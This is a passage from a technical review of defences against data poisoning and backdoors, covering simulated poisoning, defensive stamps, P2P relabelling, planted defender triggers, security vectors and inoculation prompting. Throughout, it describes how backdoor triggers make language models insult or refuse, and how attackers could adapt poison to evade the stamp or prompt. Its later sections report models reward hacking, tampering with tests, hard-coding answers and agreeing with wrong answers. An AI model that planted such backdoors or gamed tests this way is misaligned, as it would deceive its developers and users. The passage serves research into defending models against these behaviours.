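Suppose a linear classifier has weights (1, 1), and the attacker wants it to misclassify a target input, (0.5, 0.1), whose label is +1. The next training example is (0.1, 0.1), also with label +1. A gradient step of size 1 on the hinge loss adds this example to the weights, which raises the target's margin from 0.6 to 0.66. If the attacker first lowers each coordinate of the training example by 0.2, the same step lowers the target's margin to 0.54. If the defender then raises each coordinate by 0.2 before the step, the margin after the step is 0.66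 again. Both players work out how a change to the training example would affect the target's margin, then change the example in opposite directions.

A real defender can't do this, because it doesn't know which test image the attacker has chosen. Geiping and colleagues instead have the defender practise on targets drawn from the training data.

### Poisoning every batch on purpose

One round of their training goes as follows:

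1. Draw a batch of examples. Put each one into a "poison" group with probability s, and the rest into a "target" group.
2. Give the targets a wrong label, namely the most common label in the poison group.
3. Run a known poisoning attack for a few steps, changing the poison group within the budget so that training on it would push the model towards the wrong label on the targets.
4. Put the two groups back together with their original, correct labels, and update the model on them.

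For step 3, Geiping and colleagues mostly use gradient matching, an attack that aligns the parameter update from the poisons with the update that would make the model misclassify the target. The original attack took 250 steps, but five are enough here because the simulated attacker can use the exact model being trained, while a real attacker has to guess at it.

The inner player is as hostile as in standard adversarial training, but it attacks the next parameter update instead of the current answer, and the defender trains the model to resist this attack. (FLORAL, described earlier, applies a similar idea to labels.) The procedure no longer includes the defender's own change Δ. Only the simulated attacker edits the data, and the defender responds by updating the parameters. So the argument about shared data justifies borrowing the attacker's algorithm, but the method doesn't cancel any real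 poison.

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on CIFAR-10 networks with s = 0.75, which means that three quarters of each batch became simulated poison. The names refer to published attacks.

| Real attack | What the defender trains | No defence | Simulating the same attack | Simulating gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
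| MetaPoison | Whole network, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Whole network, already trained | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer only | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

The defender doesn't need to guess the real attack, since simulating gradient matching worked about as well as simulating the attack actually used, and sometimes better. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, though, so even a result of 0% is compatible with a true success rate above 10%.

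This defence reduces accuracy moderately. When the defender retrained only the last layer and faced Bullseye Polytope, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.0% to 88.6%. Standard adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 stopped slightly more attacks but reduced accuracy to 77.8%. With s = 0.5, 70% of the attacks still succeeded, so the defender has to poison most of each batch. Two filters that remove suspicious images did better than any of these, stopping every attack and keeping accuracy above 91%. However, Geiping and colleagues set the filters using the exact number of poisoned images, which a real defender wouldn't know. The filters did much worse against gradient matching when the defender trained from scratch.

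Random patches worked better than optimised ones as a defence against backdoors that use a visible patch. The attacker put a 4×4-pixel patch on 5% of the training images, and without a defence, a Firefox logo succeeded 79.7% of the time. When the defender trained against a simulated attacker that optimised its own patch for the greatest harm, the real attack still succeeded 79.9% of the time, and training took six hours instead of 17 minutes. Pasting in random pieces of other training images reduced the success rate to 25.6%, lowered accuracy by half a point and added no training time. Geiping and colleagues suggest that optimisation failed because the worst patch is hard to find that way.

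### Correcting the data with noise

Chen, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive Reasoning-Based Training-Time Adversarial Machine Learning*, keep the defender's change in the game. Their attacker can alter every example in every batch, and the defender then adds a change of its own before the model trains on the result, x″. Each side scores a round by how much it alters the loss on a clean validation set, $L_{\text{val}}$. With η for the step size,

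$$U_t=L_{\text{val}}(\theta_{t+1})-L_{\text{val}}(\theta_t)\;\approx\;-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_{\theta_t}(x''),y\big)$$

The approximation holds for small steps. The attacker wants U high and the defender wants it low, so the defender changes the example until its gradient aligns with the validation gradient. Over training, the values of U from each round add up to the total change in validation loss.

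This game is zero-sum, yet the defender's move is a helpful perturbation. It can even do more than undo the attack. In the linear example, if (0.5, 0.1) is now the validation input and the defender can change each coordinate by up to 0.3, it can turn the attacked example (−0.1, −0.1) into (0.2, 0.2). The margin after training is then 0.72, higher than the 0.66 from untouched data. Chen and colleagues likewise report that their defender can do better than one that restores the original data perfectly. In such cases the defender is doing machine teaching as well as protecting the model, and it needs clean validation data to choose what to teach.

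Two related methods add noise without modelling the attacker's moves. *HINT* (Van, Carey and Wu, 2023) computes "healthy noise" with influence functions, which estimate how a small change to a training example would affect the model's loss on other data. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) changes each training image as much as possible without degrading the model's performance on it, then adds random noise. This is meant to disrupt the poisoner's small, precise changes. "Friendly" means something different in friendly adversarial training, where the inner player must cause an error if it can.

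### A stamp that overrides the trigger

A backdoor reliably makes a model behave differently when a pattern is present. In *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023) use one for defence. They call it a non-adversarial backdoor, and they call its trigger, a 2×2 black patch in the corner of the image, a stamp.

The defender runs an existing detector to pick out some suspect training images and guesses the true label of each. If the guess differs from the label in the dataset, the defender stamps the image and gives it the guessed label. Training then proceeds as usual. Write T(x) for an image with the attacker's trigger, c for the label the attacker wants, S for the stamp and r for the defender's guess. If the detector has flagged only poisoned images, the training loss has three parts:

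$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]}_{\text{clean images}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(T(x)),c)\big]}_{\text{poisoned images left alone}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(S(T(x))),r)\big]}_{\text{poisoned images with a stamp}}$$

The model can satisfy all three by learning that the trigger means c unless the stamp is also there. Once the model is in use, the defender stamps every input. The attacker's backdoor stays in the model and would work again if the defender stopped stamping.

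On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18, the average success rate of five attacks fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.4%. The best competing defence in the comparison reduced attack success to 2.7% and clean accuracy to 90.0%. On TinyImageNet, attack success fell from 99.6% to 0.9%, and clean accuracy from 64.4% to 62.8%.

A filter has to catch nearly every poisoned image. The detector can miss more of them, but it must still flag enough. The table shows attack success for one of the attacks, with clean accuracy in brackets, as Liu and colleagues varied the share of the training set that the attacker poisoned and the share that the detector flagged.

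| Share flagged | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% (94.7%) | 100% (94.4%) | 100% (94.4%) | 100% (94.2%) |
| 1% | 1.1% (94.3%) | 29.0% (94.2%) | 53.7% (94.1%) | 82.2% (93.7%) |
| 5% | 0.8% (93.6%) | 0.4% (94.2%) | 0.5% (94.0%) | 0.6% (93.8%) |
| 10% | 0.9% (90.7%) | 0.4% (92.0%) | 0.2% (93.2%) | 0.3% (93.7%) |

If the attacker has poisoned 20% of the images and the detector flags 1%, at most one poisoned image in twenty carries the stamp, and the trigger still mostly works. If the detector flags ten times as many images as the attacker poisoned, most of the flagged images are clean, and clean accuracy drops by four points. The defender has to choose what share of images to flag without knowing how many are poisoned, although flagging 5% worked throughout this range.

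The model can also give the wrong label even when the defence stops the attack. The stamped model correctly labelled only 73% of triggered inputs, because it had learned from the defender's imperfect guesses. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the model's answers with and without the stamp and reject any input for which the two answers differ. This rejects 94% of triggered inputs and 3% of clean ones. In total, the defence either rejects or correctly labels 99% of triggered inputs.

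More accurate guesses don't always improve the defence. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images already have their correct labels, so a correct guess agrees with the dataset and the image gets no stamp. Against this attack, the defender needs wrong guesses to break the link between the trigger and the label.

### Giving a language model new labels

*P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to fine-tuning language models and uses no detector. For example, if a classifier labels film reviews 0 for negative and 1 for positive, the defender copies some training examples, adds a fixed prompt to each copy, and changes label 0 to 2 and label 1 to 3. The model then trains on both the original data and the relabelled copies. When the model is in use, the defender adds the same prompt to every input and reads 2 as negative and 3 as positive. For tasks with free-form answers, the defender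 adds a fixed prefix to the answer instead of changing a label.

The copies made up 20% to 30% of the training set. The attackers had poisoned 2% of it, or 5% when the trigger was a sentence structure. The other triggers included rare strings of letters, an inserted sentence and the wording of the prompt. The table gives the range across five or six attacks and one or two models, and its last column compares the defended model with the attacked one.

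| Task | Models | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in clean accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Qwen-3-8B, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 94.3–100% | 0.3–13.8% | +0.1 to +2.5 |
| Customer reviews | Qwen-3-8B, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 96.9–100% | 2.7–19.7% | −3.1 to +0.9 |
| News topics | Qwen-3-8B, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 92.1–99.1% | 0–2.0% | −2.4 to +0.7 |
| Mathematical problems | Qwen-3, DeepSeek-R1 | 85.1–94.3% | 0–0.8% | −2.5 to +3.5 |
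| Hateful memes | Qwen2.5-VL | 98.5–100% | 7.7–19.4% | −1.7 to −1.1 |

On a summarising task, P2P cut attack success from 95.6% to 0.2% with Qwen-3 and from 91.4% to 1.2% with DeepSeek-R1. Some of the remaining attack successes on the review tasks are probably ordinary mistakes, since a classifier with 96% accuracy will label some positive reviews negative even without a trigger.

Zhao and colleagues also offer two theoretical results. One is that P2P can reach the same accuracy as the original task. This is true but says little, because renaming the labels of the best classifier gives an equally good classifier with new names. Nothing in the proof shows that training will find it. The other result is that attack success tends to zero as training continues. With α for the chance that the model answers with a new label, they write

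$$\text{attack success}=\alpha\,\epsilon+(1-\alpha)\,\beta$$

where ε is the chance of the attacker's answer among the new labels and β its chance among the old ones. They then assume that α approaches 1 and ε approaches 0. But if α is 1, attack success is simply ε, so the proof assumes what it sets out to show. Using a new label isn't safe in itself. If the attacker wants "negative", an answer of 2 serves just as well as an answer of 0.

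The choice of examples to copy affects ε. Zhao and colleagues describe them as reserved samples collected online or generated with a language model, but their algorithm draws them from the suspect dataset. If these include a poisoned review with the label 0, its copy has the trigger, the prompt and the label 2, so training on it teaches the model the backdoor in the new labels too. The experiments suggest that this effect was weak or absent. Zhao and colleagues list the reserved samples as a possible security risk.

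Liu and colleagues' stamp method trains the model on triggered images that have a stamp and a corrected label. P2P's copies contain no such corrections unless somebody has cleaned up the labels, so its success depends on the model ignoring the trigger whenever the prompt is present.

### Merging backdoors and then removing them

The stamp and the prompt both leave the attacker's backdoor in place. Kim and Lee (2026) try to remove it in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*. They work on instruction tuning, which trains a language model on example requests and responses so that it learns to follow requests. The attacker's trigger makes the model insult the user or refuse to answer.

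The defender begins by planting four backdoors of its own. Each has a short trigger, such as "mn" or "bb", and a meaningless string of words as its response, and each replaces 1% of the training examples. The defender hopes the model will represent the attacker's backdoor in much the same way as these four, so that removing the known backdoors also removes the unknown one.

The removal uses 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check. Let x be a clean request, y its proper response, x_d the request with one of the defender's triggers, and y_d the meaningless response. The model minimises

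$$\ell_{\text{CE}}(x,y)\;-\;\lambda\,\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d\mid x_d)}\right),\qquad \lambda=0.1$$

where π is the probability the model gives to a response and σ is the logistic function. The added term rewards a proper response to a triggered request. The formula may be missing a logarithm. As it stands, when the proper response is only a hundredth as likely as the planted one, the gradient is about 200 times weaker than with the logarithm of the ratio inside σ. The correction would be weakest when the backdoor is strongest.

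Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of 52,000 examples with one of four kinds of trigger: a rare token, an inserted sentence, a sentence structure or a style of paraphrase. They tested the models on 218 requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives ranges across the four triggers and the two planted behaviours.

| Model | Accuracy without poisoning | Accuracy when poisoned | Accuracy after the defence | Attack success before | Attack success after |
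|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 57.8% | 16.5–56.9% | 48.2–55.0% | 83.5–96.3% | 0–3.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.4% | 58.3–87.6% | 76.6–88.9% | 35.8–88.5% | 0–1.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 79.8% | 66.5–77.5% | 73.4–79.8% | 7.3–95.9% | 0–2.3% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 39.0% | 18.3–35.8% | 33.5–39.4% | 39.4–87.6% | 0–1.8% |

Kim and Lee stress that the defended models lose little accuracy compared with the poisoned ones. The loss is larger when compared with models trained on clean data, between 1.5 and 13.8 points for Qwen3-8B. The defence also worked when the trigger was an ordinary phrase. On Llama2-7B, with the trigger "As my personal assistant," it cut the rate of insults from 83.5% to 0%.

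The evidence that the backdoors merge is mixed. Kim and Lee measured how each trigger shifted Llama2-7B's internal state before the removal stage, and what share of the defender's shift lay in the two main directions of the attacker's. The average share was 30% for insults and 38% for refusals, compared with the 0.1% or less expected from random directions. But with a rare-token attack that produced insults, the share was 43% for the defender's triggers and 47% for a harmless nonsense token, so that overlap may come only from inserting an odd token. The evidence for merging is stronger for attacks that rewrite the whole request, where the defender's triggers overlapped with the attacker's more than a harmless paraphrase did.

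The number of planted triggers turned out to be critical. With Qwen3-1.7B, the rates of insults were as follows:

| Defender's triggers | Rare token | Sentence structure | Inserted sentence | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.3% | 43.6% | 95.9% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

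With six triggers, the defence made the rare-token attack about ten times as successful as it had been with no defence. Kim and Lee suggest that the model had learned a general rule that anything odd in a request calls for an unusual response. Even a single trigger made the sentence-structure attack much more successful. A defender can't tune the number of triggers by measuring attack success, because it doesn't know the attacker's trigger. The choice of planted response also matters. When Kim and Lee replaced the meaningless strings with ordinary sentences, Llama2-7B's accuracy fell to between 16% and 39%, and several attacks still succeeded more than half the time.

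### Several attacks at once

Each of these experiments had only one attacker, but a dataset collected from the internet may contain poison from several people acting independently. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) put seven backdoors into CIFAR-10 at once and six into a set of traffic-sign photographs. Each backdoor had its own target class, and together they affected 8–10% of the images. The networks learned all of the backdoors and lost little accuracy on clean images.

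The researchers then tested six existing defences against the combined attacks. On average, 64% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and 84% of those on the traffic signs succeeded. Several of the defences were already weak, since an average of about 48% and 49% of attacks succeeded even when used one at a time. But combining the attacks caused some of the failures. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for a class that is unusually easy to reach with a small pattern, and no class stands out when attackers have targeted many of them. Even the best of the six defences on CIFAR-10 let three of the seven attacks succeed almost every time.

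None of the six defences adds triggers or relabelled data, so this is only indirect evidence about defences that do. The evidence is most worrying for the stamp. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues flagged images with unusually low loss early in training, using a technique from Anti-Backdoor Learning, one of the six. Alex and colleagues found that networks learn some backdoors faster than ordinary images and others more slowly. A detector that looks for fast learning may therefore flag one attacker's images and miss another's, and the missed trigger never appears with a stamp in training.

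Backdoors can also strengthen each other. On the traffic signs, a single-pixel trigger worked about 1% of the time on its own but over 90% alongside the other attacks. Alex and colleagues suspect that another attacker's patch in the same corner had trained the network to respond to that corner. A defender's stamp is also a small patch in a corner, so it might also strengthen a nearby trigger.

P2P has no detector to mislead. One attack in its tests combined several kinds of trigger, but they all led to the same answer, so the result doesn't cover attackers with different aims. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they haven't studied several attackers at once. Their results suggest that this could be a problem, because the method failed when the defender added two extra triggers, and other attackers would add more.

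Alex and colleagues' own defence removes data instead of adding it. It tracks how the loss on each image changes during training, and discards the 40% of images whose pattern differs most from that of 250 images known to be clean. Average attack success fell to 8% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on the traffic signs. In the tests with one attack at a time, discarding so much data lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 85%, from 92% without a defence.

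### Attackers who know the defence

Of these groups, only Geiping and colleagues tested injected data thoroughly against an informed attacker. Their attacker trained its own network with the same defence and settings, then computed the poison on that network. In tests that started from an already trained network, the attacker had its exact parameters. The success rates in their table account for this knowledge wherever the attack could be adapted. They also let the attacker run the defence while optimising the poison, but this weakened the attack.

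The main experiments by Liu and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Kim and Lee used published attacks that were not adapted to the defence. An attacker who knew the stamp could put it on its own poisoned images, along with the trigger and the label it wants, so that the training data would contradict the defender's rule. The same tactic should work against P2P's prompt. An attacker could also design its poison to evade the detector, as Alex and colleagues warn about their own method.

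A defender can keep the stamp or the prompt secret and change it for each model, but this works only while the defender runs the model. Anyone who publishes a model protected this way has to publish the stamp or the prompt with it, because the backdoor still works on any input that lacks them. Kim and Lee's models need no stamp or prompt, so their triggers can stay secret even after release.

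## Whether a model can train on bad data without absorbing it

Liu and colleagues' stamp and Zhao and colleagues' prompt teach a model a competing answer to poisoned examples. A defender can instead leave the bad examples unchanged and, before training, add a temporary helper that makes the model predict them. The model then has little left to learn from them, and the defender removes the helper after training. The defender plans for this loss of help, unlike the loss of a false friend's help, which misleads the defender once the model is in use.

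### Why a low loss leaves little to learn

A language model gives every possible next piece of text a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Let z be the logit of the piece that appears in the training data, and p its probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}=p-1$$

If the helper raises p from 0.2 to 0.9, the gradient shrinks from 0.8 to 0.1 in size, so the model changes much less.

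Suppose a model chooses between a harmful reply and a refusal, and training directly adjusts the gap between their logits. On its own, the model gives the harmful reply with probability 0.2, and one gradient step of size 1 raises this to 0.36. If a helper raises the probability to 0.9 during the step and the defender then removes the helper, the probability ends at 0.22.

The helper slows learning but doesn't stop it. With many small steps, the model in this example still reaches a probability of 0.5 without the helper, though it takes about 13 times as much training.

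### Unlearnable examples

The idea began as a way to stop other people from training on one's data. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) consider a person who adds invisible noise to photographs before uploading them. They call this person the defender, although the noise poisons the data for anyone who trains a model on the photographs. The defender solves the min-min problem over a network's parameters and the noise, using PGD to minimise the loss in the inner problem.

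The algorithm trains a network for a few steps, improves the noise, and repeats until the network's error rate is low. Huang and colleagues keep the training between noise updates short, presumably because a fully trained network would reach a low loss from the images alone, and the noise could then reduce it only slightly.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained without added noise classified about 95% of clean test images correctly. With a noise budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to 19.9% when each training image had its own noise pattern and to 16.4% when each class shared one pattern. Three other network designs trained with the same noise scored between 13% and 29%.

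Huang and colleagues say the noise makes a network train as if there were nothing to learn. A small gradient can't be the whole explanation, because a new network with random weights gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1, so the gradient on the right class's logit starts near 0.9 in magnitude. The network has to learn something, and the noise is the easiest thing to learn. Huang and colleagues accept that this happens when the noise has one pattern per class.

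Noisy images also don't stop a network from learning from clean ones. When 80% of the images each had their own noise pattern, accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 84.3% for a network trained on the clean 20% alone. This wouldn't help an owner who wanted to spoil the whole model, but a defender who wants a model to learn from some examples and not others needs this kind of separation.

Adversarial training largely defeats the noise. Huang and colleagues could lower the accuracy of an adversarially trained network only to 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) traces the failure to nearby points: the noise lowers the loss at the published image, but an adversarial search around that image can still find a high loss. The remedy is to choose noise that keeps even the worst nearby loss low:

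$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\;\max_{\delta'}\;\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta+\delta'),y)\Big]$$

Here δ is the owner's noise and δ′ is the change that adversarial training adds. Moon and colleagues' defence for uploaded photographs uses the same order of moves. Tao and colleagues' bound for tampered data still applies if the trainer's budget is at least as large as the owner's.

### Security vectors

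Invisible noise is hard to add to text, because changing a word is visible. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, therefore put the helper inside the model. They have in mind a company that lets customers fine-tune its language model on their own data, some of which may be harmful. Their helper, the security vectors, is a small set of extra parameters θₛ that the company can switch on and off. It works as follows:

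1. Freeze the model's own parameters θ, and train the security vectors on 100 harmful examples until the model predicts the harmful replies.
2. Continue on the same examples with two nested loops. The inner loop takes k steps on the vectors for every step that the outer loop takes on θ.
3. Switch the vectors on, freeze them, and fine-tune the model's own parameters on the customer's data.
4. Switch the vectors off before anyone uses the model.

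Steps 2 and 3 solve these problems in turn:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\Big[\min_{\theta_s}\ell(f_{\theta,\theta_s}(x),y)\Big],\qquad\qquad \min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{customer}}\big[\ell(f_{\theta,\theta_s^*}(x),y)\big]$$

The outer loop in step 2 simulates the harmful fine-tuning that the vectors will have to withstand. The company needs only the vectors from this simulation, and should start step 3 from the model's original parameters.

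Zhou and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model with safety training. GPT-3.5 rated the harmfulness of each reply to a harmful request on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies rated 5, averaged over three test sets.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary fine-tuning | With security vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples of an "absolutely obedient agent" | 60% | 0% |
| 10 harmful examples | 23% | 0% |
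| 100 harmful examples | 47% | 0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 55% | 0% |
| Profiles of 100 invented people | 4% | 0% |
| The profiles and 1,000 harmful examples | 54% | 0% |

The model still learned the harmless material. With the vectors on, it memorised every profile, even when Zhou and colleagues mixed in 1,000 harmful examples. After training on the obedience examples, it called itself an absolutely obedient agent but refused to explain how to shoplift.

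Even with the vectors, the model may have absorbed something from the harmful data. After training on 1,000 harmful examples, its score on school mathematics fell from 22.2% to 20.5% with the vectors and to 19.6% without them. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the drop came from either unforeseen learning from the harmful data or too many training steps. The protection also weakened when they fine-tuned at five times the learning rate used to make the vectors, but new vectors made at the higher rate restored it.

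The company has to run the fine-tuning itself, since anyone who has the model's parameters can leave the vectors out. The harmful examples all came from published datasets, so the experiments didn't test the vectors against data that a customer designs to get past them.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

An instruction can do the same job without extra parameters. In a method called inoculation prompting, the defender adds to the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when the model is in use. Two groups published the method in October 2025.

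Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without added instructions, the model learned both habits. When every example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in lower-case Spanish.

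Their more practical tests concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this effect for datasets of insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. But the models still wrote insecure code without the instruction.

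Tan and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a model misaligned. A defender who didn't know the trigger could still suppress the backdoor by telling the model, during training, that it was evil only when the request contained an unusual token. Telling the model just that it was evil was much less effective.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, aimed at the narrow fault. They trained Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that all cheated by returning the answer the visible test expected. With two of four instructions to write such code, the trained model later solved more problems properly than it had before training. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it still picked up correct syntax and how to follow requests. The method also reduced three other faults:

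- Llama 3 8B relied less on a false clue in restaurant reviews, where any mention of ambiance went with a high rating.
- Gemma 2B agreed less often with wrong answers to arithmetic problems.
- Qwen-2-7B wrote less abusive replies after training on abusive Reddit comments.

### A simple model of the effect

Wichers and colleagues sketch a formula for what the instruction does. Let T₀ be how strongly the model shows a trait before training, and T₀(s) how strongly it does so under instruction s. Let T* be the level in the training data. If training under the instruction brings the trait to T*, and a fraction k of that change carries over to ordinary use, then the level in ordinary use after training is

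$$T_{\text{after}}=T_0+k\,\big(T^*-T_0(s)\big)$$

Suppose the trait starts at 5%, the training data show it 90% of the time, and k is 0.8:

| Instruction during training | Trait under the instruction, before training | Trait in ordinary use, after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 90% |
| Unrelated to the trait | 5% | 73% |
| Weak request for the trait | 40% | 45% |
| Strong request for the trait | 85% | 9% |

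In the first row, the model is trained and used in the same context, so the whole change carries over. In the second, an irrelevant instruction in training still lowers the trait by 17 points, only because it is absent when the model is used. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, report that Riché and Warncke attribute part of inoculation's effect to this kind of conditioning on any fixed prompt.

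The formula also applies to traits the defender wants. If an instruction elicits a good trait along with the bad one, the model learns less of the good one too. Wichers and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on replies with two traits. When the replies were playful and brief and the instruction asked for brevity, the model learned nearly all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. Asking for playfulness when the replies were empathetic and playful also blocked the model from learning empathy, since playful replies tend to be empathetic already.

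Across 32 measurements, k was close to 1, though somewhat lower for large changes. But GPT-4.1 mini also wrote the training replies and scored the results, and the formula assumes that training fully reaches its target. Wichers and colleagues offer the formula as a rough guide to choosing instructions.

How strongly an instruction brings out a fault before training predicts moderately well how effectively it later prevents that fault, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four tests. In a fifth test, with the Qwen-2 base model, no instruction produced any cheating before training, yet several prevented it afterwards. An instruction can raise the probability of cheating, and so lower the loss, without making cheating likely enough to show up in a sample.

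### Whether the instruction's meaning matters

Both groups checked whether the content of the added instruction mattered or whether any extra sentence would have the same effect. Tan and colleagues compared an instruction saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors with a nearly identical one that didn't mention errors. Only the first prevented emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues tried unrelated instructions, such as one against using the programming language C#, and these worked much less well than requests to cheat.

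In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B that "Alice" speaks German. The instruction "You are Alice" then kept the model from starting to speak German in other contexts, but it didn't work on a model that had never learned about Alice. This fits the idea that the instruction works through what the model already expects.

Small changes in an instruction's wording can have larger effects than the change in meaning suggests. Telling Gemma to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced later agreement with wrong answers, while "respond as if" was much less effective. Requests for praise reduced later praise of users but not agreement with them. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on number lists that carried a hidden preference for owls. An instruction to hate owls blocked the preference, but one to love birds didn't, so the word "owl" seems to have mattered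 more than the sentiment.

A later result weakens the case that the label's meaning matters. Africa and Holmes used a new token that copied the model's internal representation of the word "thing". Across six tests on dangerous sports and financial advice, models trained with this token had an average danger score of 0.152 in ordinary use, compared with 0.126 for models trained with an English instruction. The training sets also contained clean examples without the label, so the model could use even a nearly meaningless label to tell the bad examples from the clean ones.

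### Tests under reinforcement learning

Both 2025 papers tested only supervised fine-tuning, where the model copies responses it is given. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and learns from a reward, so asking for bad behaviour can make the model learn it faster. If a model chooses between two responses, with a reward of 1 for cheating and 0 for the other, and cheats with probability p, the expected gradient on the logit for cheating is p(1 − p). An instruction that raises p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts this gradient from 0.09 to 0.01, but one that raises p from 0.01 to 0.5 increases it from 0.01 to 0.25, because the model gets the reward only when it cheats.

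*Countdown-Code* (2026) nevertheless found that models could cheat in training without cheating in use. Its models solve arithmetic puzzles but can also cheat by tampering with the test. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated almost 100% of the time during training, when the prompt included a sentence hinting at the loophole, but almost never cheated without that sentence. A small gradient can't explain this result, because the models had clearly learned to cheat and had tied the behaviour to the prompt.

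*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used a longer instruction that lists known ways to cheat and asks the model to use them because this helps the developers test their environments. According to the paper's title, another kind of preparation, fine-tuning on synthetic documents, doesn't inoculate a model against emergent misalignment from reward hacking.

Other evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. Africa and Holmes report that Wong, Engels and Nanda found only partial protection against reward hacking. They also report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in high-risk training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

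### Behaviour that stays within reach

If a model associates a fault with an instruction, anyone who types something similar may bring the fault back. Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models became misaligned under several other prompts, including one that only described the code they write. Models trained on insecure code presented as teaching material showed some misalignment when prompted with "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", although the original model did not.

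Inoculation had other side effects. GPT-4.1 used capitals less after it was inoculated against Spanish, and two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more willing to misbehave on request. Their preliminary experiments also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training, as the gradient example would predict.

Africa and Holmes try to prevent anyone from triggering the fault by tying it to a label that nobody can type. They add a new token to the model's vocabulary and train only that token, using about 1,000 pairs of answers, one with the fault and one without. They then use the token as the instruction during fine-tuning and delete it before release. They compare the token with an English instruction, adding clean examples to the training set in both cases.

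The table gives their results for Qwen3.6-27B on four tasks, three of them from Wichers and colleagues. Lower is better. Cheating in ordinary use and harassment are both scored out of 100. For cheating, the last three columns give the percentage of misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

| Fault | Ordinary use, no inoculation | Ordinary use, English instruction | Ordinary use, new token | English instruction typed, original model | English instruction typed, after English inoculation | English instruction typed, after token inoculation |
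|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on a metric | 78.4 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 12.0 | 14.7 | 1.6 |
| Hard-coding a test's answer | 96.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 31.5 | 75.6 | 29.7 |
| Agreeing with wrong answers | 29.8 | 17.7 | 27.4 | 51 | 50.3 | 61.5 |
| Harassment | 24.7 | 18.2 | 20.2 | 59 | 25.4 | 50.0 |

Inoculation therefore still works on a larger, newer model, though the clean examples probably account for some of the improvement. When instructed in English to hard-code answers, the original model did so 31.5% of the time and the inoculated model did so 75.6% of the time. The inoculated model had learned to hard-code answers in response to the instruction.

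The new token prevented this for hard-coding but not for agreement or harassment. The results also vary between models. On OLMo-3.1-32B, harassment in ordinary use was 8.8 without inoculation and about 20 with either kind. The token worked best on extreme-sports advice. There, typing the English instruction made 32% of Qwen's answers misaligned after English inoculation, compared with 0.1% after token inoculation. When Africa and Holmes put the deleted token back, the fault returned.

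They also tested two methods that put the helper in extra parameters. One, the inoculation adapter, resembles security vectors. It made the typed instruction less effective on two of three models, but it also erased the harmless habit of giving historical background with advice, which the defender wanted the models to learn. The other, GRAFT, directs what the model learns from known bad examples into separate parameters and then deletes those parameters. It removed more of the fault than the new token did in most tests, but on the sports data Gemma-4-31B gave historical background in only 13% of its answers with GRAFT, compared with 89% with the token.

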